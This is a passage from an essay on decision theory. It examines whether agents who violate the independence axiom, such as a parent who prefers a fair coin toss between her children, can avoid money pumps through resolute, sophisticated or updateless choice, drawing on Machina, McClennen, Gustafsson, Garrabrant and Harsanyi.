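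Wakker doubts that the mother's refusal reveals much about attitudes to risk, because she had made an announcement to her children and fairness gave her a reason to keep to it. The parent example avoids this difficulty, since nobody has made an announcement and the outcomes are only pairs of benefits. The parent's refusal of M follows from V and the decision to keep counting the risk.

Counting past risks also weakens her preference for tossing a coin. Suppose she had only a 1% chance of having to choose between A and B, and would otherwise have had a guaranteed 0.5 for each child. If she does have to choose, a fair toss raises the overall value from 0.249984 to 0.25, so she still prefers it, but only slightly. If A now improves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.92, 0.1), she chooses A without tossing. Without the past risk, she would still randomise, choosing A with a probability of about one half.

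Kim Border and Uzi Segal proved a general result of this kind in 1994. If the agent was very unlikely from the start to face her present choice, that choice can change her original lottery only slightly. If V is also smooth, her present preferences are close to those of an expected-utility maximiser. The result assumes that her plan for the rest of the original lottery is fixed. Wakker constructs a case with several possible plans where the result fails.

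An agent who counts past risks has a lot to keep track of, since her choice now can depend on anything that might have happened to her but did not. Machina suggests that she can ignore risks from long ago if they no longer affect how she ranks her options.

### Three parents and one trader

The trader again offers the parent a fair toss between A and B in exchange for K = (0.45, 0.45), and then offers her M in exchange for whichever of the two she gets. The result depends on how she plans.

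The myopic parent accepts both offers. The sophisticated parent foresees that she would end up with M, so she keeps K. The resolute parent compares all the plans open to her and finds that the best is to take the toss and refuse M, so she adopts that plan and carries it out.

| Parent | What she does | Each child's expected benefit | V at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Takes the toss, then M | 0.31 | 0.0961 |
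| Sophisticated | Keeps K | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| Resolute | Takes the toss, refuses M | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The resolute parent gives one child 0.9 and the other 0.1, rather than 0.5 each. She accepts this because each child had an equal chance of getting the 0.9. The trader loses from the exchange.

The sophisticated parent would like the resolute parent's result but can't trust herself to refuse M. She would therefore give up some of each child's benefit to have someone bar later offers. If she gives up 0.05 per child, the toss is between (0.85, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.85). Each child then expects 0.45, exactly what K provides, so she would give up at most 0.05 per child. The myopic parent would give up nothing because she doesn't think about later offers, and the resolute parent would give up nothing because she can refuse them without help.

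The sophisticated parent would pay just as much for someone to hide the result of the toss until the trader has left. If she doesn't know whether she holds A or B, trading whatever she has for M means trading the whole toss for M, and she refuses. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that people who like to randomise can be averse to information and care about when uncertainty is resolved. They trace the preference for randomising to how people value chances. If a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, giving two people a 50% chance each produces more value than giving one of them the good for certain.

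Trautmann and Wakker suggest that organisations can give their members the commitment that the sophisticated parent would pay for. Colleagues often have to share out attractive and unattractive tasks that they can't divide. A person might agree to a fair allocation beforehand and then want to withdraw when she gets the worse task. A contract that keeps her in the team lets everyone benefit from the allocation, provided the good and bad tasks even out over time.

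### McClennen's resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in the 1980s and set it out in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Wakker divides the procedure into four steps. The agent lists every available plan, works out the probabilities of the outcomes under each, picks the plan with the best lottery, and follows it throughout.

Lotito explains McClennen's view with an agent who makes Allais-type choices. She prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but she also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. She must first choose between two options:

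- a 34% chance of $2,401 and otherwise $1;
- a 34% chance of being able to choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $2,500, and otherwise nothing.

The plan she likes best is to take the second option and, if she gets the chance, gamble on the $2,500. The myopic agent sets out to do this, but when the time comes she prefers the certain $2,400. She ends up with a 34% chance of $2,400, although the first option would have paid a dollar more in every case. The sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the first option. The resolute agent follows the plan and so gets the lottery she ranked highest.

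Resoluteness protects this agent even if she gains nothing by tossing a coin. It also protects an agent who starts with a risk, like Yudkowsky's player with the switch. She can move the switch to the risky setting before the die is rolled and leave it there.

McClennen compares the three agents by the principle each gives up. The myopic agent gives up dynamic consistency, since she abandons her plan. The resolute agent gives up separability, since what she does at the later choice depends on the 66% chance of nothing that she has already survived. The sophisticated agent keeps both principles, but the value she places on a plan depends on whether she has to carry it out in steps. If the parent could press a button that took the toss and refused M in one step, she would press it, and the button would be worth the 0.05 per child to her. When she must refuse M herself, she doesn't consider the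 plan available.

Lotito considers Machina's and McClennen's solutions substantially equivalent because their agents make the same choices, though the two solutions explain those choices differently. After the coin has favoured A, Machina's parent does not want to exchange it for M, because her preferences include the risk she ran. McClennen's parent can admit that she would choose M if she were starting afresh, but she keeps A because she resolved to. Critics of resolute choice mostly attack her putting the plan ahead of a fresh comparison.

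### Offers she did not foresee

A plan made before the toss can't mention an offer that nobody had thought of, but the resolute parent can still ask what she would have planned if she had known about it. She would have refused M before the draw. If the trader instead offers (0.6, 0.6), a plan to accept it after either result would have been worth 0.36, and a plan to accept it only in place of A would have been worth 0.2625. Both are better than the 0.25 she gets by refusing, so she accepts.

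An offer of (0.55, 0.55) is harder to judge, because she has to know what the trader would have done if the coin had favoured B. If he would have made the same offer, she would have planned to accept it either way, and each child would have had 0.55 instead of an expected 0.5. But if he would have made the offer only in place of A, the plan to accept it is worth about 0.236 before the coin is tossed, and she should refuse.

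Wakker discusses two ways of handling the branch that did not occur. Under *committed updating*, which he says other authors routinely use, the agent treats her choice in that branch as fixed by her original plan. Under *strategic updating*, which he proposes, she pairs each option she has now with the choice in the other branch that goes best with it. Suppose the trader would offer (0.55, 0.55) after either result. A parent who uses committed updating and holds A assumes that she would have kept B in the other branch, so she refuses. If she holds B, she assumes that she would have kept A, so she also refuses. She turns down a sure improvement for both children because, in each branch, she assumes that she would have refused in the other.

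Wakker proves that strategic updating always selects what the resolute agent would have planned. He allows that committed updating is reasonable for someone who was misinformed about her options, if she knows that in the other branch she would have chosen under the same false impression. The parent is in this position if the unexpected offer could only have come after the coin favoured A.

A simpler method is for the agent to keep using the local utility of the fair toss, which scores A and B at 0.5 each. She then rejects M, which scores 0.31, and accepts (0.6, 0.6), which scores 0.6. In effect, she accepts an offer if the two benefits add up to more than 1.

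A trader can't lead a parent who follows this method to a sure loss. After the toss, every trade she accepts leaves her with an expected total of at least 1. That rules out both children ending up below 0.45 however the coins land, because the total would then always be less than 0.9.

She can still make bad trades, because local utility is unreliable for a change as large as replacing half of a lottery. Suppose the trader offers (0.1, 0.95) after either result. The benefits add up to 1.05, so she accepts, and the first child gets 0.1 for certain. She values that outcome at 0.095, less than half the value of K. The second child has gained, so this isn't a sure loss, but she would have refused the trade if she had applied V to the whole lottery.

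### What the theorems require

Gul and Lantto's case for betweenness doesn't depend on a trader. It also applies to the resolute parent, because her plans follow the kind of ranking they assume, one that is continuous and respects dominance. They consider two requirements besides the one about options that remain available, and prove that each of the three is equivalent to betweenness.

One assumption is that the agent can plan for each branch separately. In one example, a commuter has two equally good plans for Monday. She can drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. If she can plan for rain and sun separately, then driving in the rain and walking in the sun must be just as good as either original plan.

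The parent fails this test. "A on heads and B on tails" and "B on heads and A on tails" are both best plans, each worth 0.25. If she combines the first half of one with the second half of the other, she gets A on heads and A on tails, which is worth 0.09. She can accept A on heads because she would have accepted B on tails, so to meet this requirement, she would have to ignore her reason for tossing the coin. Planning each branch separately would certainly save her effort, but that makes the requirement a better argument about the effort of planning than about whether her preferences are rational.

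The example also shows that she has to choose a plan before the toss. If she hasn't, then after heads she can choose A and claim that she would have chosen B on tails, or choose B and claim that she would have chosen A. Under strategic updating, the two choices are equally good, and so is a fresh toss. Wakker expects some readers to see these claims as empty promises, since they concern a branch that can no longer occur. He replies that those readers are objecting to resolute choice itself.

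The other requirement is that, for each decision problem, there is some utility function whose expected value the agent's choices maximise. The function may change from one problem to the next. An agent who satisfies betweenness meets this requirement, but the parent doesn't, because she strictly prefers a fair toss to either A or B.

Planning is harder under betweenness than under expected utility. *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) examines agents who work backwards through a decision problem and meet a condition called sequential consistency. If such an agent has betweenness or rank-dependent preferences, she can depart from expected utility at no more than one stage.

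Dekel and colleagues study the same conflict in games. A player chooses a mixed strategy, uses a randomising device to select an action, and then decides whether to take it. Her strategy is dynamically consistent if she is willing to take whichever action is selected. They prove that equilibrium strategies are dynamically consistent in three models with different assumptions.

In the model based on Machina, where past risks still count, every equilibrium strategy is consistent, whatever the shape of V. But game theorists can no longer analyse the last part of a game on its own and work backwards, because a player's preferences there depend on what came before.

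In the model based on Karni and Safra, the player applies the same V before and after using the device. Equilibrium strategies are consistent if V is quasi-convex, but may not be if she likes mixing. For example, the parent's best choice between A and (0.2, 0.6) is a mixture, but she prefers (0.2, 0.6) to A, so if the device selects A, she won't carry it out.

She could restrict herself to mixtures that she would carry out, as Karni and Safra propose, but a small change in a lottery can then cause a large change in what she chooses. If she can't toss again, she will carry out a fair toss between A and B because she values them equally. If B improves from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.1, 0.901), she would refuse to carry out A if the toss selected it. She therefore has to take B outright, and the value of her best available choice drops from 0.25 to 0.0901. Such jumps undermine the standard proof that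 a game has an equilibrium. To secure an equilibrium that players will carry out, Dekel and colleagues assume that V is both quasi-convex and quasi-concave, which means that it satisfies betweenness.

The last model is based on Segal's work and gives up the reduction of compound lotteries. It assumes compound independence, which means that when two-stage lotteries differ in only one branch, the player prefers the one that is better in that branch. A player who sees herself as moving first then always has a consistent equilibrium strategy. But a parent with these preferences would lose her reason to accept the trader's toss. She ranks both A and B equally with a guaranteed 0.3 for each child, so by compound independence she can replace both with that guarantee. The toss is then worth only 0.09 to her, and she keeps K.

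### The couple who might move to California

Garrabrant, whose geometrically rational agents include the parent, defends a form of resolute choice with an example. Alice and Bob, a married couple, are deciding where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California next week. He would like California much more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They decide to move to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't.

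Garrabrant doesn't give utilities, but the following numbers fit the story if the couple, like the parent, multiply their expected utilities.

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Boston | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| California | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

If they plan on Boston as the alternative to California, Alice expects 0.6 and Bob expects 0.9, for a product of 0.54. If they plan on Atlanta, Alice expects 0.64 and Bob expects 0.86, for a product of about 0.55. So they prefer Atlanta as the alternative to California, even though they prefer Boston to Atlanta in a direct choice, which violates independence.

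A trader could try to exploit the agent as in Green's Theorem 2. He lets them start with the plan that has Boston as the alternative and charges them a penny to change it to Atlanta. If Bob doesn't get the job, he charges them another penny to change it back. They would then have the plan they started with and be one or two pennies poorer.

Garrabrant replies that the couple don't want to change back. When they chose Atlanta, they took account of how well Bob would do if he got the job, and that reason still holds after the bad news. They care about fairness across everything that might have happened, so Bob can accept a worse result in the one case where the job falls through. Garrabrant calls this being *updateless*, because after learning that California is impossible, the couple still take into account that it was once possible.

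Keeping to their plan protects Alice and Bob from the trader. Being able to toss a coin would not have been enough. Once California is ruled out, a couple who looked only at the remaining options would choose Boston outright, because moving any probability to Atlanta would lower the product of their expected utilities.

Some readers of the example suggest that the couple instead agree to move to Boston if Bob doesn't get the job, and that he then compensate Alice. Garrabrant agrees that if they could transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities and settle the difference between themselves. He chose the decision of where to spend the rest of their lives because side payments can't easily make up for something so large.

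Garrabrant extends the reply to a couple who never made a plan. Bob gets the job and they prepare to move, but the funding for the job disappears overnight. They have never compared Atlanta with Boston, so they ask what they would have chosen if they had thought about it in advance, and they move to Atlanta.

To answer that question, Alice and Bob must decide how likely the California job once was. With the utilities in the table, choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's utility by 0.2 and lowers Bob's by 0.2, so they shift probability to Atlanta only while Alice's expected utility is lower than Bob's. If the chance of the job had been below 20%, they would have planned on Boston. If it had been above about 56%, they would have planned on Atlanta. Between those values, they would have planned to toss a weighted coin.

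## Whether a rational agent may be bound by a draw that is over

The parent can defeat the trader by sticking to the result of the first toss. But when she holds A = (0.9, 0.1) and turns down M = (0.31, 0.31), she does so because of B = (0.1, 0.9), which she can no longer get. The main arguments for the independence axiom are meant to show that a rational agent wouldn't do this.

### Hammond's theorem

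Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem concerns an agent's choices in decision trees, which have points where she chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and an outcome at the end of every path. Writers usually divide his requirements into separability, dynamic consistency and reduction. In a tree, reduction means that she wants the same lottery whether she chooses in stages or all at once.

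These conditions imply independence. Suppose that, in a single choice, she picks pX + (1−p)Z over pY + (1−p)Z. Suppose the choice is then staged, so that chance gives her Z with probability 1−p and otherwise lets her choose between X and Y. By reduction, she plans to choose X. By dynamic consistency, she does choose X if she reaches that choice. By separability, she would also choose X if she were simply offered X or Y. The steps also work in reverse, so she ranks X and Y as she ranks their mixtures with Z.

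Hammond's theorem derives the agent's ranking from her behaviour instead of assuming one. If that behaviour is also continuous, she maximises expected utility. According to Grilo (2026), Hammond regards a 2022 article on avoiding predictably regrettable consequences as an advance on his 1988 paper, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*.

The parent accepts reduction, because her V depends only on the overall probabilities. One commenter under *On The Independence Axiom* offers reduction as the best argument for independence apart from money pumps, on the grounds that a 50% chance of a 50% chance of an apple is just a 25% chance of an apple. The parent agrees and still violates independence, so reduction alone can't establish the axiom. She has to give up separability or dynamic consistency.

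### How much independence the premises support

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, looks for the weakest premises that support each version of the axiom. Every argument uses two principles. According to prospect guidance, an agent may not follow a plan at any point where she prefers the prospect of another available plan. According to preferential invulnerability, a set of preferences is irrational if it would force her, in some possible situation, to violate a requirement of rationality.

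These two principles are enough to rule out preferring X to Y while also preferring pY + (1−p)Z to pX + (1−p)Z. Suppose again that chance either gives the agent Z or lets her choose between X and Y. If she would choose Y, that choice would go against her preference for X. If she would choose X, then before the draw she is already following a plan she likes less than the plan to choose Y. One objection is that she isn't choosing anything before the draw. Gustafsson replies that plans concern choices still to come, and that the tree could begin with an earlier choice.

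Everyone with a preference for mixing violates this version of independence. Suppose she prefers X to Y but likes some mixture of the two better than X. Let Z be X itself. She then prefers X to Y, but prefers Y mixed with X to X mixed with X, which is just X. (If X and Y are equally good to begin with, continuity lets us find a slightly better lottery to use in place of X, with the mixture still ahead.)

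In the parent's case, X is (0.2, 0.6), which she values at 0.12, and Y is A, which she values at 0.09. A fair coin gives her X on heads and a choice between X and A on tails. Before the toss, she values the plan to take A on tails at 0.1925 and the plan to take X at 0.12. Once the coin lands tails, she would rather have X. This case needs no trader, because the decision tree consists only of her own coin toss and her choice, on tails, whether to abide by it.

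Tossing another coin after tails doesn't remove the conflict. Her best overall weight on A is 16/35, so before the first toss she wants to take A on tails with probability 32/35. But if she starts afresh after tails, she wants to take it with probability 16/35.

The two-premise argument doesn't apply to everyone who makes Allais's choices. In the example Gustafsson uses, Gamble 1 pays $1 million for certain, and Gamble 2 has a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Gamble 3 has an 11% chance of $1 million, and Gamble 4 a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people prefer 1 to 2 and 4 to 3. These preferences don't settle how someone ranks the parts of the gambles taken separately, so they don't by themselves violate the version above.

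To catch them, Gustafsson assumes that a strict preference survives if every outcome of the preferred option gets slightly worse. With a dollar taken off every outcome of Gambles 1 and 4, a fair coin decides whether the agent chooses between the reduced Gamble 1 and Gamble 2, or between the reduced Gamble 4 and Gamble 3. She takes the reduced gamble either way. Overall, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, minus a dollar in every case. If she had taken Gambles 2 and 3, she would have had the same chances and kept the dollar.

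Neither argument yields expected utility theory. Gustafsson shows this with a deliberately implausible theory that sorts outcomes into good, neutral and cancelling ones. A lottery's value is its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but mixing either evenly with a cancelling outcome gives a lottery worth zero. The theory therefore isn't expected utility theory, even though it satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and both versions of independence considered so far.

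To reach the standard axiom, Gustafsson must exclude an agent who prefers X to Y but is indifferent between their mixtures with Z. If X is made slightly worse, but she still prefers it to Y, the mixture containing X becomes worse than the mixture containing Y, and the two-premise argument applies. This step requires dominance and transitivity, and completeness is also needed to exclude agents who can't compare the mixtures.

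| What the version forbids | Premises besides prospect guidance and preferential invulnerability | Enough for expected utility? |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring X to Y, and Y's mixture with Z to X's | None | No |
| Preferring X's mixture with U to Y's, and Y's mixture with V to X's | Margin for strict preferences, weak dominance | No |
| Preferring X to Y without preferring X's mixture with Z to Y's | Margin, strong dominance, transitivity, completeness | Yes |
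| Ranking X and Y differently from their mixtures with Z | The same as in the row above | Yes |

In 2020, Gustafsson thought that sequential dominance arguments couldn't establish completeness. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) claims to offer compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only an argument close to a money pump for continuity.

### Dominance and the parent

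Dominance seems the safest of these premises. Suppose we can pair the outcomes of two lotteries so that the outcomes in each pair are equally likely, and the agent prefers the first lottery's outcome in every pair. Weak dominance requires her to prefer the first lottery. (Strong dominance allows ties in some pairs.) Gustafsson thinks no compelling violation of independence conflicts with weak dominance, and cites Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's choices but accepts a stronger principle.

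The parent's preferences do conflict with this principle. She prefers M to both A and B, so whether the coin lands heads or tails, she prefers M to the outcome of the fair toss. Yet she values the toss at 0.25 and M at 0.0961. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that Diamond's preference for the coin toss violates a principle of this kind. They consider the preference permissible because an agent can be indifferent about who gets a good and still care how the chances of getting it are distributed.

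The parent can therefore reject the arguments for the three stronger versions of independence. This helps her little, because she already violates the weakest version, and the argument for that one doesn't use dominance. But it does distinguish her from an agent with cautious expected utility, who likes mixing where only her own money is involved. That agent respects dominance as long as each of her utility functions increases with money.

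### Whether separability assumes what is at issue

Machina objects that arguments like Hammond's rely on separability, which is the disputed independence axiom applied after the draw instead of before it. An agent who violates independence doesn't value each branch of a lottery separately. Requiring her to disregard a branch once chance rules it out means requiring her to value the remaining branch by itself, which she rejects.

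Gustafsson's argument relies on separability, though it isn't listed as a premise. Gustafsson assumes that an agent who prefers X to Y in a simple choice still prefers X to Y after a draw that could have given her Z. Machina's parent prefers M to A in a simple choice, but she prefers A to M after the toss favours A, because she judges both by their place in the whole lottery. She therefore satisfies prospect guidance before and after the draw.

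Garrabrant makes a related complaint in a comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*. As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for utility assumes that once you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds where you observed something else. The post treats this as the same assumption that independence makes about the branches of a lottery.

A premise can be close to the conclusion and still be true, so separability needs its own assessment. One commenter defends it by arguing that an agent who violates it passes over an option that satisfies her preferences better. The commenter finds it odd to avoid money pumps because they cost money and then to accept this loss. In the parent's case, the loss is small, and she would lose more by satisfying separability. Judged afresh, A is worth a guaranteed 0.3 per child to her and M is worth 0.31, so she loses the equivalent of 0.01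 per child by refusing M. If she can't refuse it, she has to stay with K = (0.45, 0.45) instead of taking a toss worth 0.5 per child.

Another commenter argues that separability undermines itself. If a separable agent could turn herself into someone who keeps commitments, she would do so, because that would then be her best option. The parent would likewise choose, before the toss, to become someone who refuses M. This shows that resoluteness is useful to her, but not that refusing M is rational once she holds A. Similarly, a person might benefit from becoming someone who carries out foolish threats, but that would not make it rational to carry them out.

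Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of independence, which the post discusses, compares the axiom to a rule about evidence. If one experimental result would make an action look better and the other would make it look no worse, the action should already look better. The parent breaks this rule if she applies the same V after the toss, because she rejects M before the toss even though she knows it will look better to her whichever way the coin lands.

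The comparison is weaker than it looks, because she learns nothing from the coin about how good M is. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the toss changes the children's chances, which are what she cares about. Before the toss, the children have equal chances of the large benefit, but afterwards one child has it and the other has no chance of it. If chances matter for their own sake, she has a reason to rank the options differently once those chances have gone. This does not settle whether she should act on the new ranking, and advocates of resolute choice hold that she should not.

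### Acting against a preference or changing it

In the forum debate, the philosopher Elliott Thornley summarises an objection from *Money-Pump Arguments* to a resolute agent who carries out a plan that goes against one of her preferences. If she still has that preference when she acts, she is choosing against it, which seems irrational as a way of getting what she wants. If she has changed her preferences to fit the plan, she is no longer defending the preferences that made her exploitable.

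*On The Independence Axiom* answers with ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. Her aim covers the whole course of her wealth, so she neither acts against it nor revises it. Commenters doubt that she is a good example. One points out that expected-utility maximisers keep to their plans too, so the post would need a case in which she sticks to her plan even though a fresh look at the remaining options favours something else. Another argues that, over a long series of bets, someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her final wealth would make the same choices without violating independence. The post's author denies this for processes in which gains add up instead of compounding.

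The answer suits Machina's parent better. She ranks whole lotteries by the same V before and after the toss, but her ranking of what lies ahead changes. She has abandoned her original preferences if V was her ranking of whatever she might still get, but not if it was her ranking of complete plans.

This leaves her with a narrower position than the one she began with. She can still defend non-linear preferences over complete plans against the objection, but not a V that she applies afresh to every new set of options. McClennen's parent faces a greater difficulty, because she admits that she would choose M if she were starting afresh. The parent has to deny that a choice must always serve the preference she would have without the plan.

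*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) grants that a resolute agent can't be exploited but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute, because the rationality of an action is a local matter. Being resolute could still be permissible. But if an act's rationality depends only on what the act can still achieve, then the agent's refusal of M looks like a mistake, even though she is better off for being able to make it.

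Bradley and Stefánsson argue that an agent can keep to the draw without acting against any of her preferences. In their example, a planner can give a good to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, with a small loss to the winner. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. After the toss, she could avoid the loss by giving the good to the person who was left out. They argue that she should still give it to the winner, because a chance is a benefit in itself, even to someone who goes on to lose, and ignoring the result would take that benefit back. She can predict that she will see it this way, so she is both sophisticated and resolute. Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this combination wise choice.

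Their defence works only where a past chance still benefits someone. They don't think it extends to Allais's choices, because someone who can now remove the risk of winning nothing has the same reason to do so however earlier draws turned out. For those choices they would instead give up reduction and let the agent value a staged gamble differently from a single draw. By the same reasoning, someone who likes to mix lotteries over her own money can't appeal to fairness between people. If she gives up reduction, she may no longer want a toss that resolves before the trader's next offer.

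### How far back the lottery begins

One commenter in the forum debate likes non-linear preferences but not resolute choice, because resolute choice needs a special time at which the agent fixes her strategy. In an invented example, nothing happens before the first choice, so she can fix it then, but a real parent has already been through many draws and has no obvious starting point.

Suppose that she must choose today between A, B and a fair toss. Counting from today, the toss is best. Now suppose that a fair coin decided yesterday whether she would have this choice, and that the children would otherwise have received B. Counting from yesterday, she should take A outright, because this makes A and B equally likely overall. Suppose also that on the day before, another fair coin could have given the children A and ended the process. Counting from then, A already had a probability of one half,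 so she should take B outright. The three calculations use the same V and differ only in their starting date.

Machina lets her ignore old risks that no longer affect her ranking, but the children's past chances do affect it. Garrabrant's updateless agents would go back as far as they can, so they must estimate the probability of things that never happened. Bradley and Stefánsson's view suggests a more natural limit. If past chances matter because she gave them to the children, she need not count draws that had nothing to do with her. They also mention a compatible explanation, that the winner of a toss owns the good and the loser has no further claim to it. On that view, the toss is binding from the moment the children had a stake in it.

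These limits apply to fairness and don't guide an agent who randomises for other reasons. The commenter suspects that most of what people want to do with such preferences doesn't raise the problem, and would like a theory that covers only those cases. The commenter also thinks sophisticated choice is in a worse position, because an agent who reasons backwards needs the decision tree to have a definite end.

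### Paying for what was free

A sophisticated parent avoids the sequence from K to M by keeping K. *On The Independence Axiom* originally cited such agents as further proof that one can violate independence without being money-pumped. Thornley objected that, on the usual definition, an agent has been money-pumped if she knew the whole decision problem in advance and still paid for something she could have kept for free, which sophisticated agents sometimes do. The author accepted the correction and added a note that sophisticated choice is exploitable in a way that resolute choice is not.

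Suppose the parent already owns the fair toss between A and B, and the trader announces that he will offer her M after the coin lands. She foresees that she will accept, which would leave each child with 0.31. She will therefore pay him as much as 0.19 of each child's expected benefit to stay away. Yet if she simply refused M, she would keep the whole toss without paying him.

If she can toss a second coin between M and whatever she holds, she foresees an expected benefit of about 0.400 per child, so she would pay at most about 0.10. Randomising roughly halves what he can charge with his threat but doesn't eliminate it. The threat is also credible, since he would profit from making the offer.

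Gustafsson gives a general recipe for such pumps. It works against any agent who uses backward induction and violates the weakest version of independence, provided her strict preferences would survive a small enough payment. Before the draw, the agent can pay a small amount for a mixture that contains Y, or pay nothing and choose between X and Y later. She knows she would later choose X, which makes the free option worse by her own preferences, so she pays, even though she could have had the same mixture free by choosing Y later.

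One commenter made the stronger claim that a pump would take unlimited amounts of money from a sophisticated agent. The trader sells her an incentive to carry out her plan, then cancels its effect with an incentive to abandon it, then sells her another, and so on. The commenter withdrew the claim after someone pointed out that the agent would keep paying only if she always thought the next offer very unlikely, and that any agent who is always wrong will lose money.

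Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that any violation of independence leads to situations in which the agent avoids information. For example, the sophisticated parent is willing to pay for someone to hide the result of the toss. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that counting this against a preference for spreading chances begs the question. The parent wants to decide what each result will mean before she learns which one occurred, but she doesn't dislike information as such.

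That reply explains why she wants to hide the coin, but it doesn't excuse the payment to the trader, which leaves both children with less than they would have had under another plan she could have followed. A sophisticated agent will answer that she couldn't have followed that plan, because she would not have refused M. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if she could follow it intentionally, and only her own later preference prevents that. The disagreement about sophisticated agents is largely about whether an agent's own predictable choice is a fact to plan around or is still up to her.

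### The treat after a fair toss

The parent example rules out redescription by stipulating that outcomes are only pairs of benefits. Suppose a defender of expected utility drops that stipulation and counts "A after a fair toss" as a separate outcome. Suppose also that A and B each have a utility of 0.25 when they follow a fair toss, A chosen outright has a utility of 0.09, and M has 0.0961. The parent then maximises expected utility. She trades K for the toss and afterwards refuses M, because accepting it would mean giving up 0.25 for 0.0961. Redescribing the outcomes therefore restores the axiom and also protects her from the trader, because it makes her behave as the resolute parent does.

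The new outcomes cause a technical difficulty. The axioms require the agent to rank every lottery over outcomes, including one that gives "A after a fair toss between A and B" with certainty. No such lottery can exist, because if A was certain, the toss wasn't fair.

Most of the forum debate concerns a different objection, that redescribing the outcomes can make any behaviour consistent with independence. *On The Independence Axiom* distinguishes two ways of using the axiom. If outcomes can include feelings, history and the method of randomising, no choice could violate independence, so the axiom is no guide to what to avoid. If outcomes are things like money or years of life, some patterns of choice do violate it, including the one Allais described.

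Thornley thinks Allais's choices may still be consistent with independence. Someone who gets nothing after giving up a sure million may be more disappointed than someone who expected nothing, and getting nothing is a worse outcome when it comes with disappointment. This explanation can be tested. Another commenter proposes the same gambles with a charity as the beneficiary and a chooser who will never learn the result, so that disappointment could play no part. One person replied that they would still make Allais's choices if the stake was a million, but not if a friend stood to win ten dollars. The thread mentions no experiment of this kind.

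A redescription is therefore more informative when it names something that the agent would feel or that a child would receive, because we can take that thing away and see whether the preference remains. "After a fair toss" names only a fact about the past. Someone may sincerely say that this fact matters in itself, but she then accepts that a finished draw can give her a reason, and separability loses its appeal even though the axiom formally holds. Bradley and Stefánsson concede much the same when they say that, if outcomes include the chances people had, the planner satisfies separability in form but perhaps not the idea behind it.

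The post also discusses a 2010 attempt by a forum writer called Academian to reduce the problem. On this view, when the theory makes a parent indifferent between tossing a coin for a car and giving it to one child, it means only that she wouldn't give up any chance of something important for the sake of the toss. She may still have a weak preference for tossing. This would cover a parent who uses fairness only to break ties, but not the parent in the example, who values A the same as a guaranteed 0.3 for each child and the toss the same as a guaranteed 0.5.

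### Unanimity and Harsanyi's theorem

When a preference for mixing comes from fairness, we can also ask how the people concerned would judge it. In the parent example, each child wants a higher expected benefit for itself. The ex-ante Pareto condition requires that one option be better than another if it gives everyone a higher expected benefit. The parent's V satisfies this condition.

Her V also makes her a kind of ex-ante prioritarian. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. An ex-ante prioritarian applies this to expected benefits. She puts each person's expectation through a function that rises ever more slowly, then adds the results. If that function is the logarithm, the sum ranks lotteries exactly as the product of the expectations does.

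One objection to ex-ante prioritarianism is that it violates a sequential version of the Pareto condition, which forbids a series of choices that leaves everyone with a lower expectation than another available series would. In the trader's first scheme, the parent exchanges K for the toss, which raises both children's expectations. She then exchanges A for M, which benefits one child but harms the other. Neither choice violates the ordinary Pareto condition, but together they leave each child with 0.31 instead of 0.45.

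Foresight doesn't protect the parent from this objection. The sophisticated parent keeps K, and each child gets 0.45, although taking the toss and refusing M would have given each an expected 0.5. Only the resolute parent satisfies the sequential condition here. The objection is therefore as strong as the money pump, but it appeals to the children's interests and doesn't depend on whether the parent regrets anything.

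Prioritarians who look at final benefits instead of expected ones do no better. With the same logarithms, an ex-post prioritarian prefers M to the fair toss, because A and B are both so unequal. Each child's expected benefit is 0.31 under M and 0.5 under the toss, so this ranking violates even the ordinary Pareto condition in a single choice.

Harsanyi's theorem limits the alternatives. Both children maximise their own expected benefit, and the parent respects their unanimous preferences, as the Pareto condition requires. If she also satisfied the expected-utility axioms, she would have to maximise a weighted sum of the children's expected benefits, perhaps with unequal weights. She maximises a product instead, so she violates the independence axiom. The ex-post prioritarian keeps the axioms and gives up the Pareto condition.

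Critics can use the theorem against any group that wants to rank options as Garrabrant's couple does. A parent who uses equal weights can simply add the expected benefits, which gives the fair toss a score of 1, K 0.9 and M 0.62. She takes the toss and refuses M, so she does as well against this trader as the resolute parent does, without needing any special resolve. On the critics' view, the group should agree on weights once and then maximise the weighted sum.

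But she also scores A and B at 1 each, so she would be just as content to give A outright and leave the second child with 0.1. Diamond's complaint still applies to her. The theorem shows that a group can't care about equal chances in the parent's way while satisfying all of Harsanyi's conditions, and a defender of such groups will reply that this is a reason to question the independence condition. The answer affects which guarantee the children need. If the parent adds, the second child needs a separate guarantee that the parent will toss the coin. A parent who multiplies already wants to toss it, but the child who wins needs a guarantee that she will respect the result.

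## What people do when they can toss a coin or revise a plan

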